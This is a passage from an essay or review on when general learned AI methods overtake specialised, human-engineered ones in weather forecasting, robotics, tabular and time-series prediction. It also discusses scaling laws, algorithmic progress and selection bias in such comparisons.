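The argument that networks generally cannot extrapolate is therefore weak for temperature and stronger for wind. A local record may also fall within the range a network has learned from other places, since 40°C is extraordinary in London but ordinary in Seville, and the same network trains on both. The 2022 tests cover only one year and do not include rainfall, and only 28 heat cases exceeded their records by the largest margin that Van Velthoven and colleagues examined.

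### Hybrids and forecasts made directly from observations

NeuralGCM, which Dmitrii Kochkov and colleagues at Google published in 2024, keeps the equations for large-scale air movement and replaces the hand-written parametrisations with a neural network. Backpropagation can run through the equation solver, so the network can learn from the error of a whole forecast. Kochkov and colleagues reported accuracy competitive with learned systems up to ten days ahead and with ECMWF's ensemble up to 15 days ahead. The model also reproduced several decades of climate but, despite keeping the equations of motion, did not extrapolate to substantially different future climates. Its ensemble forecasts for 2022 exist only on a coarse 1.5-degree grid and lack temperature near the ground, so Wessel and colleagues tested it on temperatures higher up.

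Other hybrids leave both models intact. NOAA combines a learned ensemble with its physics ensemble. Another method, spectral nudging, pulls the largest weather patterns in a physics model toward a learned forecast, while the model's equations determine the finer detail. Even ECMWF's AIFS now contains a few physical rules that prevent impossible outputs, such as negative rainfall.

Some researchers are also replacing data assimilation with learned methods. *FuXiWeather2* (2026) describes a system that learns to estimate the starting state and then forecasts from it. The system beat HRES on 91% of error measures, but each was scored against its own analysis, so the two had different targets.

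ECMWF's AI-DOP (Direct Observation Prediction) departs furthest from physics-based forecasting, because it neither trains on ERA5 nor starts from a physics-based analysis. According to ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026), the network reads the latest 30 hours of observations in six-hour windows, builds its own internal description of the atmosphere, and predicts future observations. A real-time prototype can produce forecasts within minutes of receiving the latest data. It runs at grid spacings of about 100 km and 30 km and so far uses data from only some of the available instruments.

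| Design | Calculation of the next state | Starting state | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | Equations and hand-written parametrisations | Physics-based analysis | None, though people tune the formulas |
| GraphCast, GenCast, AIFS | Learned | Physics-based analysis or ERA5 | ERA5, often with later analyses |
| NeuralGCM | Equations for large-scale flow, learned for the rest | ERA5 | ERA5 |
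| WeatherNext 3 | Learned | Analysis and recent satellite images | Analyses, station readings and satellite rainfall |
| AI-DOP | Learned | Learned from recent observations | Observations |

AI-DOP still contains human knowledge of the atmosphere. People choose and check the instruments' data and arrange it on a grid. Some of AI-DOP's inputs are wind estimates that other programs derive from the movement of clouds.

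## Robots

Robot researchers have no archive comparable to the decades of recorded weather on which meteorologists could train networks. People have put enormous amounts of text and photographs online, but hardly anyone has recorded what a robot's cameras saw together with the commands its motors received. Researchers have made the most progress where they found ways around this shortage. For walking, they generate the data in a simulator. For handling objects, they start with a network already trained on images and text, then train it further on recordings of people and robots at work.

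### Modules and end-to-end networks

The traditional way to make a robot put a mug on a shelf is to divide the job among modules. A perception module estimates the mug's position from camera images. A planning module uses the geometry of the arm to compute a path that avoids obstacles. A control module calculates the forces that keep the arm on the path, often with a proportional-derivative (PD) controller:

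$$\text{torque} = k_p\,(q^* - q) - k_d\,\dot q$$

Here $q$ is the angle of a joint, $q^*$ is its target, $\dot q$ is its speed, and engineers choose the constants $k_p$ and $k_d$. With $k_p = 20$ and $k_d = 2$, a joint that is 0.2 radians short of its target and turning toward it at 1 radian per second receives a torque of 4 − 2 = 2 newton-metres. If the joint is moving at the same speed but is 0.05 radians short, the torque is 1 − 2 = −1 newton-metre, which slows it before it overshoots.

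Ken Goldberg, a Berkeley roboticist who co-founded Ambi Robotics, a maker of package-sorting machines, calls such methods "Good Old-Fashioned Engineering" in *Closing the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics* (2025). He stresses that engineers can test, repair and replace each module separately, and can often guarantee how it will perform. But the modules depend on models that people can write down, and nobody has a simple formula for the shape of a crumpled towel. Errors also pass from one module to the next. If the perception module misjudges the mug's position by two centimetres, the arm moves to the wrong place even if it follows its planned path exactly.

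An end-to-end system uses one network to turn camera images into movements, which is what Sitzmann recommends in the dispute over 3D vision. It usually learns by imitation. A person steers the robot through a task by remote control (teleoperation), and training looks for the parameters that make the person's actions most probable:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t, \ell)\big]$$

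Here $o_t$ stands for the camera images and joint positions at time $t$, $\ell$ for the instruction and $a_t$ for the recorded movement. This is a language model's pretraining objective, with movements in place of words.

### Walking

Reinforcement learning on a real robot would be slow and destructive, because the robot starts with random movements and falls constantly. In a simulator, thousands of copies can practice at once, and falls do no damage. In 2021, Nikita Rudin and colleagues at ETH Zurich trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk on flat ground in under four minutes on one graphics processor, and on uneven ground in 20 minutes. They then ran the learned policies on the real robot.

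The simulator supplies the laws of motion, much as the rules of chess gave AlphaZero the result of every move, but a simulator is always slightly wrong. If every simulated floor has a friction coefficient of 0.8, the policy may learn a gait that slips on a real floor with 0.5. Researchers therefore randomise the friction, body weight or motor strength for each simulated robot and push it at random moments, so that the policy has to find a gait that works under all these conditions. If real conditions are within the range, the policy should work on the real robot too. People choose the range, and one that is too wide can produce an overly cautious gait.

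People also write the reward. A simplified version might be

$$r = e^{-(v^* - v)^2/0.25} - 0.02\,\lVert a_t - a_{t-1} \rVert^2$$

The first term rewards a speed $v$ close to the commanded speed $v^*$, and the second penalises abrupt changes in the motor commands. If the commanded speed is 1 metre per second, a smooth gait that reaches 0.8 metres per second, with a squared change of 2, earns 0.85 − 0.04 = 0.81. A gait that reaches the full speed by vibrating the legs, with a squared change of 15, earns 1 − 0.30 = 0.70. Without the second term, the vibrating gait would score higher, and it could ruin the motors. Real rewards usually have several more terms, for example for energy use and for bumping the knees. The commanded speed defines the task, but some of the penalties encode the designers' ideas about how to walk. These penalties are much shorter than a hand-written walking controller,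 and the network still has to find the gait itself.

The same training method can work for many different robots. Ai, Dai and colleagues trained a single policy on about 1,000 computer-generated bodies with two, four or six legs. It then controlled real robots without further training, including some whose joints the researchers had restricted.

This success has not extended to handling objects. Goldberg accepts that simulated data works well for robots that walk, fly or do backflips, but calls it "notoriously unreliable" for manipulation. Grasping depends on tiny deformations and on friction that changes with microscopic features of a surface. A simulation error of less than a millimetre can cause a robot to drop a glass of water.

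### From camera images to hand movements

To make robots handle objects, researchers use vision-language-action models, which are language models with image input, trained further to output movements. *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes one from the company Physical Intelligence that controls wheeled robots with two arms.

When a person tells the robot, for example, to put the dishes in the sink, the network divides the pictures from the robot's four cameras into patches, as the Vision Transformer does. It also turns the instruction and the robot's joint positions into text tokens. A transformer with about 2 billion parameters, pretrained on web images and text, then writes a short subtask such as "pick up the plate".

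A second transformer, with 300 million parameters, generates the next 50 actions from the images and the subtask. Each action is a list of 18 or 19 numbers that set targets for the arms, grippers and torso and a speed for the wheels. Like SimpleFold, this transformer uses flow matching, which here turns random numbers into plausible actions in ten steps.

The robot carries out 50 actions per second, so one batch covers a second of movement. PD controllers track the targets. There is no separate path planner or collision detector, so control is the only one of the three traditional modules that remains.

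Physical Intelligence had only about 400 hours of data from mobile robots, collected in about 100 homes. In the first stage of training, 97.6% of the examples came from other sources, such as stationary robot arms, laboratory tasks and captioned web images. Removing the data from other robots made the model significantly worse at household tasks. Removing the web data did not significantly change its overall performance on those tasks, but made it much worse at following instructions about unfamiliar kinds of objects. People also labelled the subtasks in the robot recordings by hand, and experts talked the robot through whole chores one step at a time.

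### Success rates in unfamiliar conditions

Black and colleagues tested π0.5 in three real homes that were not in its training data, with ten trials per task. They awarded points for each step, so a robot that put half the dishes in the sink earned about half the points. They reported consistent success on tasks lasting two to five minutes. In mock homes, a model trained on data from 104 locations did about as well as one trained on data from the test homes. π0.5 could not work some drawer handles, its arm could block its view of a spill it was supposed to wipe, and it sometimes opened and closed a drawer repeatedly.

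Physical Intelligence ran these tests on its own model. *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) compared the company's earlier model, π0, with three others on four real tasks, including unzipping a bag and folding shorts.

| Model | Standard conditions | Unfamiliar objects in new positions |
|---|---|---|
| π0 | 72% | about 58% |
| ACT, which learns each task from its own demonstrations | 48% | 5% |
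| OpenVLA and RDT-1B | about 13% | 6–7% |

Broad pretraining seems to have kept π0 working when the objects changed. But a general design alone did not guarantee good performance. OpenVLA and RDT-1B are also pretrained general models, and they did far worse than the specialist model ACT under standard conditions.

More recent models continue to improve on unfamiliar objects. In *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026), a model with additional pretraining earned 82.5% of the points on long tasks outside its training conditions, compared with 47.5% for a baseline without it. Each task had only ten trials, which leaves a lot of uncertainty. A robot that succeeds in eight of ten trials could have a true success rate anywhere from about 44% to 97%.

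### Scaling laws for robot data

Robot researchers have started to measure how much each increase in data is worth, as language researchers did in 2020. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) trained policies for single tasks, such as pouring water, and tested them in more than 15,000 runs on real robots. The gap between a policy's score and a perfect score of 1 followed a power law in the number of different rooms and objects in the training data:

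$$1 - \text{score} \approx \beta X^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha < 0$$

$X$ can be the number of training rooms, of objects, or of rooms that each contain a different object. Repeating the task in the same room stopped helping after about 50 demonstrations. Policies for four tasks were trained in 32 rooms, with one object in each room and 50 demonstrations per object. They succeeded in 85% to 92.5% of trials in eight unfamiliar rooms with unfamiliar objects, with five trials per room. For two of the tasks, four people collected all the data in an afternoon.

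The last few percentage points require training in many more rooms. A policy that places a computer mouse on its pad scored 0.93 after training in 32 rooms, and the fitted law predicts that a score of 0.99 would take 1,191 rooms. The researchers did not test this prediction. Each policy performs only one task and depends on a vision network pretrained on ordinary images. When the researchers trained the same network from scratch, the score for pouring water fell from 0.90 to 0.03.

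A cheaper source of variety is video of people using their own hands, filmed from the wearer's point of view. Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *EgoScale*, trained a model at NVIDIA on up to 20,854 hours of such video. Software estimated the position of each hand, and the researchers converted it into joint angles for a robot hand with 22 movable joints. The error in predicting human hand movements followed

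$$L = a - b \ln D$$

where $D$ is the number of hours and $a$ and $b$ are constants. Each doubling of the data lowers the error by the same amount, $b \ln 2$. Going from 1,000 to 20,000 hours is a factor of 20, so the same improvement again would take 400,000 hours. The formula must fail eventually, because it would otherwise predict an error below zero.

*HumanScale* (2026) found the same relation between 100 and 5,000 hours, and *Motus2* (2026) found it between 2,000 and 20,000 hours of video from paired cameras. Both results concern prediction error, which is an uncertain guide to success. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* reports that a similar error measure often failed to match performance on real robots. Zheng and colleagues found a strong correlation between prediction error and real-robot performance for their own model. On five difficult tasks, such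 as unscrewing a bottle cap and moving liquid with a syringe, real-robot performance rose steadily with the amount of video. Pretraining on the human video and then on a small set of matched human and robot recordings raised the average success rate by 54% over a model without pretraining. The matched set included four hours of robot data, but four of the five tasks also required 100 robot demonstrations each.

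*Open-HumanWAM* (Ma, Li et al., 2026) extended the range to 50,000 hours and measured success directly, though in simulation. Success in unfamiliar conditions rose in proportion to the logarithm of the hours, and faster when the added hours also covered more tasks and places. On real robots trained further on four tasks, pretraining raised average success from 2.5% to 67.5% when the researchers changed the tablecloth and lighting. Without task-specific training, adding 45,900 hours of human video to 14,600 hours of robot data raised success on 20 real tasks only from 20.0% to 30.5%.

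The human videos need a lot of preparation. Ma and colleagues started with about 104,000 hours and discarded more than half because of hidden hands, unstable tracking or inactivity. They also converted every hand's movements into those of a two-fingered gripper. If a person's thumb and index finger are 1 cm apart when closed and 9 cm apart when open, a distance of 5 cm becomes a half-open gripper. These conversions use geometric rules written by people, applied to the data instead of built into the network, and they recover explicit 3D positions from video.

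### The dispute over the data gap

In August 2025, Goldberg estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model, a figure he took from Kevin Black, first author of *π0.5*. The figure is plausible, since Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens are roughly 11 trillion words, which would take about 86,000 years to read at 250 words per minute without a break. The largest teleoperation dataset Goldberg knew of contained about one year of robot experience and had taken slightly less than a year to collect. At that rate, robots would need about 100,000 years to catch up.

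Goldberg doubted simulation and also argued that ordinary online video would not fill the gap. YouTube contains about 35,000 years of video, but he did not expect anyone to be able to extract precise finger movements from flat pictures in the foreseeable future. He proposed combining learning with classical engineering now, so that robots become reliable enough to sell and collect data while they work. Ambi's package-sorting machines had gathered 22 years of data in four years, with people stepping in a few times an hour when a machine dropped a package. Goldberg has a commercial interest in this approach, but he agrees with Sutton that purely learned systems will eventually win and disputes only how soon.

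Other roboticists had debated the question in May 2025 at ICRA, the field's largest conference, and published their arguments in *Data will solve robotics and automation* (Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2025). According to MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics*, Daniela Rus argued that clean physical models fail outside controlled settings and that nobody can derive a task like folding laundry from first principles. Russ Tedrake described a two-armed robot that learned to core and slice apples. As its training data grew to cover more tasks, it began to recover from mistakes in ways that engineers had once programmed by hand.

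Leslie Kaelbling replied that systems without models may work "until they suddenly don't", which is unacceptable where failure is dangerous. Aude Billard argued that robotics differs from language because real data is scarce and tasks vary without limit. Frank Park added that physics offers useful inductive biases, such as the principles of motion and force. Animesh Garg favoured a hybrid, and Tedrake thought robots would probably need both data and models.

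The amount of data has since grown quickly. In November 2025, the start-up Generalist reported in *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* that it had 270,000 hours of recordings, or about 31 years, and was adding 10,000 hours a week. It declared that robotics was "no longer limited by data". At 10,000 hours a week, it would collect about 59 years of experience per year and take roughly 1,700 years to reach 100,000 years of experience. By April 2026 it had half a million hours, and Ma and colleagues cite another model, Dyna-2, that trained on a million.

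Generalist's *GEN-1* describes the strongest results so far from this approach. The company pretrained the model on recordings from devices that people wore while working, with no robot data, then used about one hour of robot data for each task.

| Task | No pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuum cleaners | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |

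Generalist ran the tests itself and acknowledges that some tasks did not reach 99%. It attributes the improvement partly to reinforcement learning, human guidance and the code around the model, not just to pretraining data. At 12 seconds per box, a 1% failure rate means about three failures per hour of continuous work, close to what Goldberg reports for Ambi's machines.

People who expect scale to win can point out that these models needed far less than 100,000 years of data, and that even noisy estimates of hand positions proved useful. *HumanNet* (2026) found that 1,000 hours of human video prepared a model for robot work about as well as 100 hours of robot data. If that ratio holds more widely, people can narrow the gap by wearing cameras at work.

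Goldberg's side can reply that the new hours are mostly recordings of people, which contain no robot commands, and that the videos also lack the forces between fingers and object. The best success rates came after training on the specific task with a specific robot. Without this step, a model trained on 60,000 hours of combined data still failed more than two-thirds of the time in the test by Ma and colleagues. In *Robotics, Art, and the 100,000-Year Data Gap* (Goldberg and Euchner, 2026), an interview published in January, Goldberg still described a massive shortage of real-world data, especially for skilled handling.

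The new results are stronger evidence against Goldberg's pessimism about video than against his advice on engineering. They show that imprecise human data improves robot policies, but GEN-1, *π0.5* and *EgoScale* were compared with other learned systems, not with a well-built modular system on the same task. A similar omission in olympiad geometry made a learned method look better than it was.

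## Why general methods overtook specialised ones, and where structure stayed

The outcomes of the eight contests varied. The last column of the table lists the human-designed structure that remained and, in brackets, where it is in the system.

| Field | What people built in | What replaced it | Did the order reverse? | Structure that remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess and Go | Hand-written evaluation of positions | Learned networks with search | Yes, in Go in 2016 and chess in 2017, but a hybrid has led chess since 2020 | Rules of the game (environment); chess-specific inputs and search (architecture, code) |
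| Speech and text | Grammars and translation features | Statistics, then neural networks, then general language models | Yes, first in speech, then in translation in 2016 | Selected text and expert-written answers (data) |
| Images | Hand-designed features, later convolution | Learned features, later transformers | Yes for features, in 2012; roughly a tie for convolution at large scale | Augmentation and choice of images (data); convolution in small models (architecture) |
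| Programming and mathematics contests | Selection procedures, geometry engines, formal proofs | General reasoning models | Yes, in 2025 | Test cases and grading (reward) |
| ARC-AGI | Hand-written grid operations | General reasoning models | Yes, in 2024 on the first version and 2026 on the second | Memory settings (code) |
| Protein structure | Pair table, built-in rotation | Diffusion models, plain transformers | Partly: a plain transformer still trails on hard proteins | Pair table (architecture); structures predicted by older systems (data) |
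| Weather | Equations of motion, formulas for clouds | Networks trained on past weather | Yes, on most measures since 2022, less clearly for record winds | Physics-based reconstructions (data) and starting states (code) |
| Robots | Modules for perception, planning and control | End-to-end networks | Open for handling objects, because tests lack strong modular rivals | Simulators and reward terms (environment); joint controllers (code) |

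### When the curves cross

The error of a learning system often falls as a power of the compute it uses, as it does for language models. Suppose a general method and a specialised one follow

$$E_{\text{general}} = 100\,C^{-0.3}, \qquad E_{\text{specialised}} = 30\,C^{-0.1}$$

where $C$ is compute as a multiple of today's budget. The specialised method starts with less than a third of the error. But ten times as much compute halves the general method's error and takes only a fifth off the specialised method's. The two are equal when $C^{0.2} = 100/30$, so $C = (10/3)^5$, or about 410. If compute grows fivefold a year, this takes 3.7 years.

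| Year | Compute | Error, general method | Error, specialised method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 30 |
| 2 | 25 | 38 | 22 |
| 4 | 625 | 14.5 | 15.8 |
| 6 | 15,625 | 5.5 | 11.4 |

A researcher who compared the methods in year 2 would find the specialised one far ahead, and could not tell from that comparison alone that the general one would soon overtake it.

If both exponents were 0.3, the curves would never cross. The specialised method's error would stay at 30% of the general method's, and the general method would need 55 times as much compute to match it, which would keep it two and a half years behind at fivefold annual growth. The timing is also very sensitive to the exponents. If the specialised method's exponent were 0.2 instead of 0.1, the crossover would come at about 170,000 times today's compute, after seven and a half years. The outcome therefore depends on whether the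 built-in structure only lowers the starting error or also changes the exponent, which sets how steeply the error falls.

### Measured slopes

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured such a difference in slope between transformers and LSTMs, the standard recurrent networks before 2017. They trained both at sizes from 1.6 million to between 20 and 30 million parameters. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extending the fitted lines to the compute levels of 2017 gives a factor of about 77. The LSTM's bias toward recent words is the kind of assumption that Sutton expected to become a burden, although it is mild and not specific to language.

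Built-in structure can also make the scaling slope steeper. *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (2025) found that, among networks that predict the forces between atoms, designs with more symmetry had larger scaling exponents. Running a plain network on several transformed copies of each input at test time and combining its answers lowered the error by a constant factor but did not change the slope. Adding a loss term that penalised breaking the symmetry also did not give the benefits of a symmetrical architecture.

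Theory suggests why some symmetries save more data than others. According to *The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression* (2023), a symmetry can increase the effective number of examples or reduce the number of dimensions in the problem, and the number of examples needed depends exponentially on the number of dimensions. For example, if a planet's northern and southern hemispheres have mirrored temperatures, a learner that knows this needs half as many measurements to predict temperature at any given accuracy. If temperature depends only on latitude, the saving from knowing this grows with the accuracy required. The learner might need 10 measurements where another needs 100, and 100 where the other needs 10,000.

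Rotation is a continuous symmetry, like the one in the second planet, so dropping it may have given AlphaFold 3 and SimpleFold a flatter slope. Their comparisons with other models could not show this, because nobody scaled up both kinds of design side by side. Such experiments are rare. *Does equivariance matter at scale?* (2024) notes that little research links built-in assumptions to scaling, and suggests that the transformer may be too well established in language for people to ask. Rezaee looked for studies that tracked the gap between a general language model and a matching specialised model as both were scaled up, and found none.

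### Pooled effort and suitable hardware

A general method also benefits from more people's work. A more stable way to train transformers, developed by a laboratory for its chatbot, helps everyone who trains them, including biologists, whereas a better formula for pawn structure helps only chess programs.

Particle physics is an example from a field with much less money for AI than industry has. At the Large Hadron Collider, physicists use neural networks to recognise which sprays of particles, called jets, came from a heavy type of quark. *Machine-Learning Scaling Laws for LHC Physics* (Vigl, 2026) matches physicists' designs to the computer-science papers they came from. Physicists adopted a network for graphs within about a year of its publication, and the transformer within about five. They improved their jet networks mainly through these borrowed designs and better inputs, while training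 with around $10^{18}$ FLOP, some seven orders of magnitude below the largest industrial runs.

Vigl's group then enlarged an existing design to 86 million parameters and trained it on 7.7 billion jets with about $4 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP. It improved as the fitted scaling law had predicted. In his slides, Vigl estimated that the gain for one search, for pairs of Higgs bosons, could equal five to eight years of data taking. The search has to recognise four such jets at once, so its statistical strength grows with the square of the network's efficiency but only with the square root of the data. Recognising 10% more jets is therefore equivalent to having about 46% more data. The training jets are simulated, however, so they depend on physicists' knowledge of collisions, and the gain on real collisions could be smaller.

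The same slides include a small case of a general method overtaking a specialised one. In the standard analysis, one network labels the jets and a second uses the labels to judge the whole collision. A single network trained on the collision task from the start did worse at first, then did better than the two-stage system. People had chosen the labels because they could interpret them, but the labels left out useful information. Letting the first network pass on 128 numbers per jet, pretraining it on more data and then training both networks together raised the strength of the signal by 40%.

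Chips also favour some methods over others. In 2020, Sara Hooker, a computer scientist then at Google, used the term "hardware lottery" for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available chips and software, even if a rival is better in principle. Suppose a specialised network needs half as many operations as a transformer, but its irregular steps use only 10% of a chip's capacity, while the transformer's large matrix multiplications use 50%. The specialised network will take 2.5 times as long. Manufacturers then widen the gap by designing their next chips for transformers, because that is what their customers run.

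The hardware lottery has probably helped general methods in most of the eight fields, since nearly all of them train on chips built for matrix multiplication. Stockfish is an exception, because its developers designed its network for ordinary processors.

### Algorithms and compute as sources of progress

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by how much less compute a newer method needs for the same result. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that language models became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. The compute developers used grew about ten-million-fold over roughly the same period, so algorithms accounted for a little under 40% of the combined gain on a logarithmic scale.

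To find which inventions produced the 22,000-fold gain, Gundlach and colleagues took a small modern transformer and replaced its components one at a time with older versions. Most changes accounted for less than a factor of two. The separate gains over the LSTM multiply to 21.7-fold, but all the changes together gave only 7.9-fold, because their effects partly overlapped.

The rest, in their account, depends on scale. In an extrapolation to $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, a typical budget for notable models in 2023, the move from LSTMs to transformers contributes a factor of 352. Hoffmann's correction to the balance between parameters and training text contributes 3.7, and everything else 2.6, for a total of about 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, the first two changes account for 88% of the gain, and both help far less at small budgets. At $10^{16}$ FLOP, algorithmic progress over the period might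 amount to a factor of 20, less than the factor of 32 that Moore's law would give in ten years.

The measured rate of algorithmic progress depends on the baseline. Modern models often use a mixture of experts, a design that activates only part of the network for each token. If such models are always twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer, they show no further progress from year to year against that baseline. Measured against an LSTM, the same series of growing models improves by about 63% a year, although nobody has invented anything new.

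These totals rest on a long extrapolation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that the LSTM runs stopped below $10^{17}$ FLOP, about five orders of magnitude short of the budgets in question. The curves may bend in between. Ho and colleagues also tried letting the exponents change over time and found the effect negligible. But they fitted their model to published systems, in which compute and calendar time rose together, and such data can hardly distinguish a new invention from an old one that helps more at scale. Gundlach's controlled experiments are better evidence that scale-dependence exists, though not of how large it is at the frontier.

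*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the finding but offers another explanation. Researchers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because compute was growing and they were looking for such algorithms. With fixed budgets, they might have found better small-scale methods instead. If so, the past decade shows how general methods perform when spending on compute grows rapidly, but is weaker evidence of how they would have performed otherwise.

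Much of what people call algorithmic progress is better data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models using combinations of seven model recipes and seven public text collections, dating from 2019 to 2025. At $10^{19}$ FLOP, the newest data was equivalent to a 12.0-fold increase in compute and the newest recipe to a 3.7-fold increase, as measured by ten fairly easy benchmarks. Their models were tiny, and they suspect that the main value of model research was in keeping very large training runs from breaking down.

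The crossover pattern may also apply to how people choose training data. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites a study which claims that filtering the training text helps at small compute budgets, helps less as compute grows and eventually does harm. A small network has to use its limited capacity on the best documents, while a large one can also learn something from mediocre ones.

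Epoch AI guesses that the compute needed for a given capability, counting both pretraining and the later stages, falls about tenfold each year, with an 80% chance that the true factor is between 2 and 50. That range is wide enough to be consistent with almost any division of credit between compute, data and algorithms.

### Structure that moved

Most of the surviving structure in the table is outside the architecture, which fits Rezaee's conclusion that specialisation moves instead of disappearing. His main examples come from research groups that shared no authors or institutions. Chemists who fed molecules to language models as strings of text found that the models lost track of rings and branches, and reconnected the models to tools that work on the molecule's graph. Researchers working on tabular data added an attention pattern that encodes which entries belong together.

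The failures that these repairs address can be large. In one experiment that Rezaee cites, researchers asked a language model the same question about the same graph and changed only how they described the graph in words. Accuracy varied by between 5 and 62 percentage points, depending on the task. A graph network would not have this problem, because its calculation does not depend on the order in which the connections are listed.

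Chemistry also has a counterexample in MoLFormer, a transformer trained on 1.1 billion molecules written as text. It beat graph networks on several prediction tasks without taking graphs as input. Smaller models of the same kind had trouble with rings.

A second rater checked Rezaee's rule for selecting papers, and their agreement score was 0.53, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so another reviewer would have built a somewhat different collection. The larger problem is that "relocated" can describe almost any outcome. If structure counts as specialised only when people would have to replace it in another field, the ARC-AGI memory settings hardly qualify. AlphaFold's pair table and the weather services' physics-based analyses do qualify, and the review's conclusion holds up well in those two fields.

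Slow feedback is another reason to build human knowledge back into AI systems. *The FIL Hypothesis* (Rozanov, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) calls the time between an answer and its verification the feedback information loop (FIL). AlphaGo Zero, DeepSeek-R1 and AlphaProof each learned from millions of games or problems that a computer could check in under a second. Run one after another, a million checks take 12 days at one second each, 114 years at one hour each and more than 2,700 years at one day each.

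With a total time $B$, checks that take $\tau$ each and $k$ checks running in parallel, a system can test $M = kB/\tau$ candidates. If each has a probability $p$ of being right, the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1 - (1-p)^M$$

Suppose each candidate has a probability $p$ of 0.001 of succeeding, and a system has one day and a single test machine. With one-second checks, it can test 86,400 candidates and is practically certain to succeed. With ten-minute checks, it can test 144, and its chance of success is 13%. If an expert's advice about where to look raises $p$ to 0.01, that chance rises to 76%. The same advice would make almost no difference with one-second checks.

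To test the idea, the researchers had language models write fast programs for graphics processors, a task where each program takes minutes to check. One version of the system repeatedly revised its program using the test results. The other also received human-written prompts for whichever stage was failing (compiling, running or giving correct answers). With the prompts, the share of correct programs rose from 21% to 33% for gpt-oss-120b, and from 2% to 12% for a version of Alibaba's Qwen3. The programs became only slightly faster, if at all. A Qwen3 model with additional training on code got 22% of programs right without the prompts and 23% with them.

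That last comparison supports Sutton as much as the hypothesis, because more data made the advice nearly redundant. The experiment also never varied the feedback time, so it cannot show that slow feedback made the prompts useful. And the 114 years of checking would take about six weeks on a thousand machines.

Rozanov and colleagues also list protein folding among the problems with feedback in under a second. Feedback is that fast only when a prediction is compared with a structure already in the archive, not when a new structure is confirmed in a laboratory. A field can therefore avoid slow feedback if earlier generations have recorded enough answers, as they had in biology and weather forecasting. Where no such archive exists, as in much of chemistry and medicine, the argument for expert knowledge is stronger.

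### Tables and time series

Small models have stayed competitive longest on tables, such as a bank's records of its borrowers. The usual method is gradient-boosted trees, which are small decision trees built in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it. One tree might predict the price of a house from its floor area, and the next might add $20,000 if there is a garden. This suits tables because their columns mean different things, and a column's effect on the outcome often jumps at some threshold.

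Large language models outperform trees mainly when given only a handful of labelled rows, because they have already learned something about subjects such as borrowers and houses. With more rows, the trees do better at a much lower cost. Tabula-8B, a language model adapted to tables, seemed to beat the trees by 5 to 15 percentage points. Another group then found test data in its training set, and showed that its base model reached 92% of Tabula-8B's accuracy without any training on tables.

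The stronger challenger to boosted trees is TabPFN, a transformer trained on a huge number of artificial tables. It reads a new table with its labelled rows and predicts the missing labels without further training. It beat boosted trees on small tables, and later versions handle up to 10,000 rows. Rezaee reports that across 142 datasets, models of this type did best on small and medium tables whose new rows resembled the old ones. Trees and other methods did as well or better when the new rows came from a later period or a different group.

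This crossover is the reverse of the one in image recognition, where the transformer needed the most examples. TabPFN does best on tables with little data because it can draw on what it learned in pretraining. Boosted trees are also a general learning algorithm, which works unchanged on loan and patient data. Their continued success counts against large neural networks, but hardly against general methods.

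Large models have done worse at forecasting a series of numbers, such as electricity demand. Researchers removed the language model from three well-known forecasting systems and tested the stripped versions on 13 datasets. These did better than the originals in most comparisons and took up to a thousand times less computing time. Shuffling the order of the past values barely changed the original systems' forecasts, which suggests that they made little use of that order. Pretrained models that work directly on numbers have done better, and one of them, TiRex, led a standard benchmark.

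Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that no single design will ever be best across all time series. They derive a limit on accuracy that improves only with the square root of the length of the record, so halving the error takes four times as many years of data. Measuring more often within the same years helps little. A model for power grids can make up for this by using the laws of electrical circuits, but those laws are no use for predicting share prices. They also cite two trading contests on Kaggle, each with more than 3,000 teams, in which the winners combined boosted trees with ordinary neural networks. Hand-made input features were central to one of the winning entries.

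The limit seems right for a single short series, such as a country's monthly inflation, but less convincing where many related series exist. The weather models learned enough from a few decades of data because each moment covered the whole globe. The contests are a small sample chosen by people arguing for a position, and the winning entries were mostly general learning algorithms that used inputs chosen by humans.

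### Selection bias

People learn about general methods from their famous victories, which are a poor sample. Suppose general methods had overtaken specialised ones in 30 of 100 fields, and that 90% of those cases became well known, compared with 20% of the fields where nothing changed. The public would hear of 27 fields where general methods had won and 14 where they had not, and would conclude that general methods win about two-thirds of the time rather than 30%.

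The eight contests above are a selective sample. Each has a clear score, and large companies entered nearly all of them. Several attracted AI researchers because feedback was quick and easy to get. A field where an expert's formula still works well enough, and where nobody has spent millions trying to beat it, produces no contest to report.

Flawed comparisons add to the problem. Of the 12 on which Rezaee relies most, only four reported or controlled each side's compute, and in four the general model had information that the specialised one lacked. For example, when the task was to fill in missing facts in knowledge graphs, a text model was given written descriptions of people and places, while the specialised systems had only the links between them. Auditors have also found that test data is publicly available for four of eight widely used table benchmarks, which helps models trained on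 web text.

Some errors favour specialised methods. Automatic scoring often marks a language model's correct answer as wrong because the format is unexpected, which never happens to a system built to produce that format. Researchers who review the return of specialised parts also tend to find cases where they did return.

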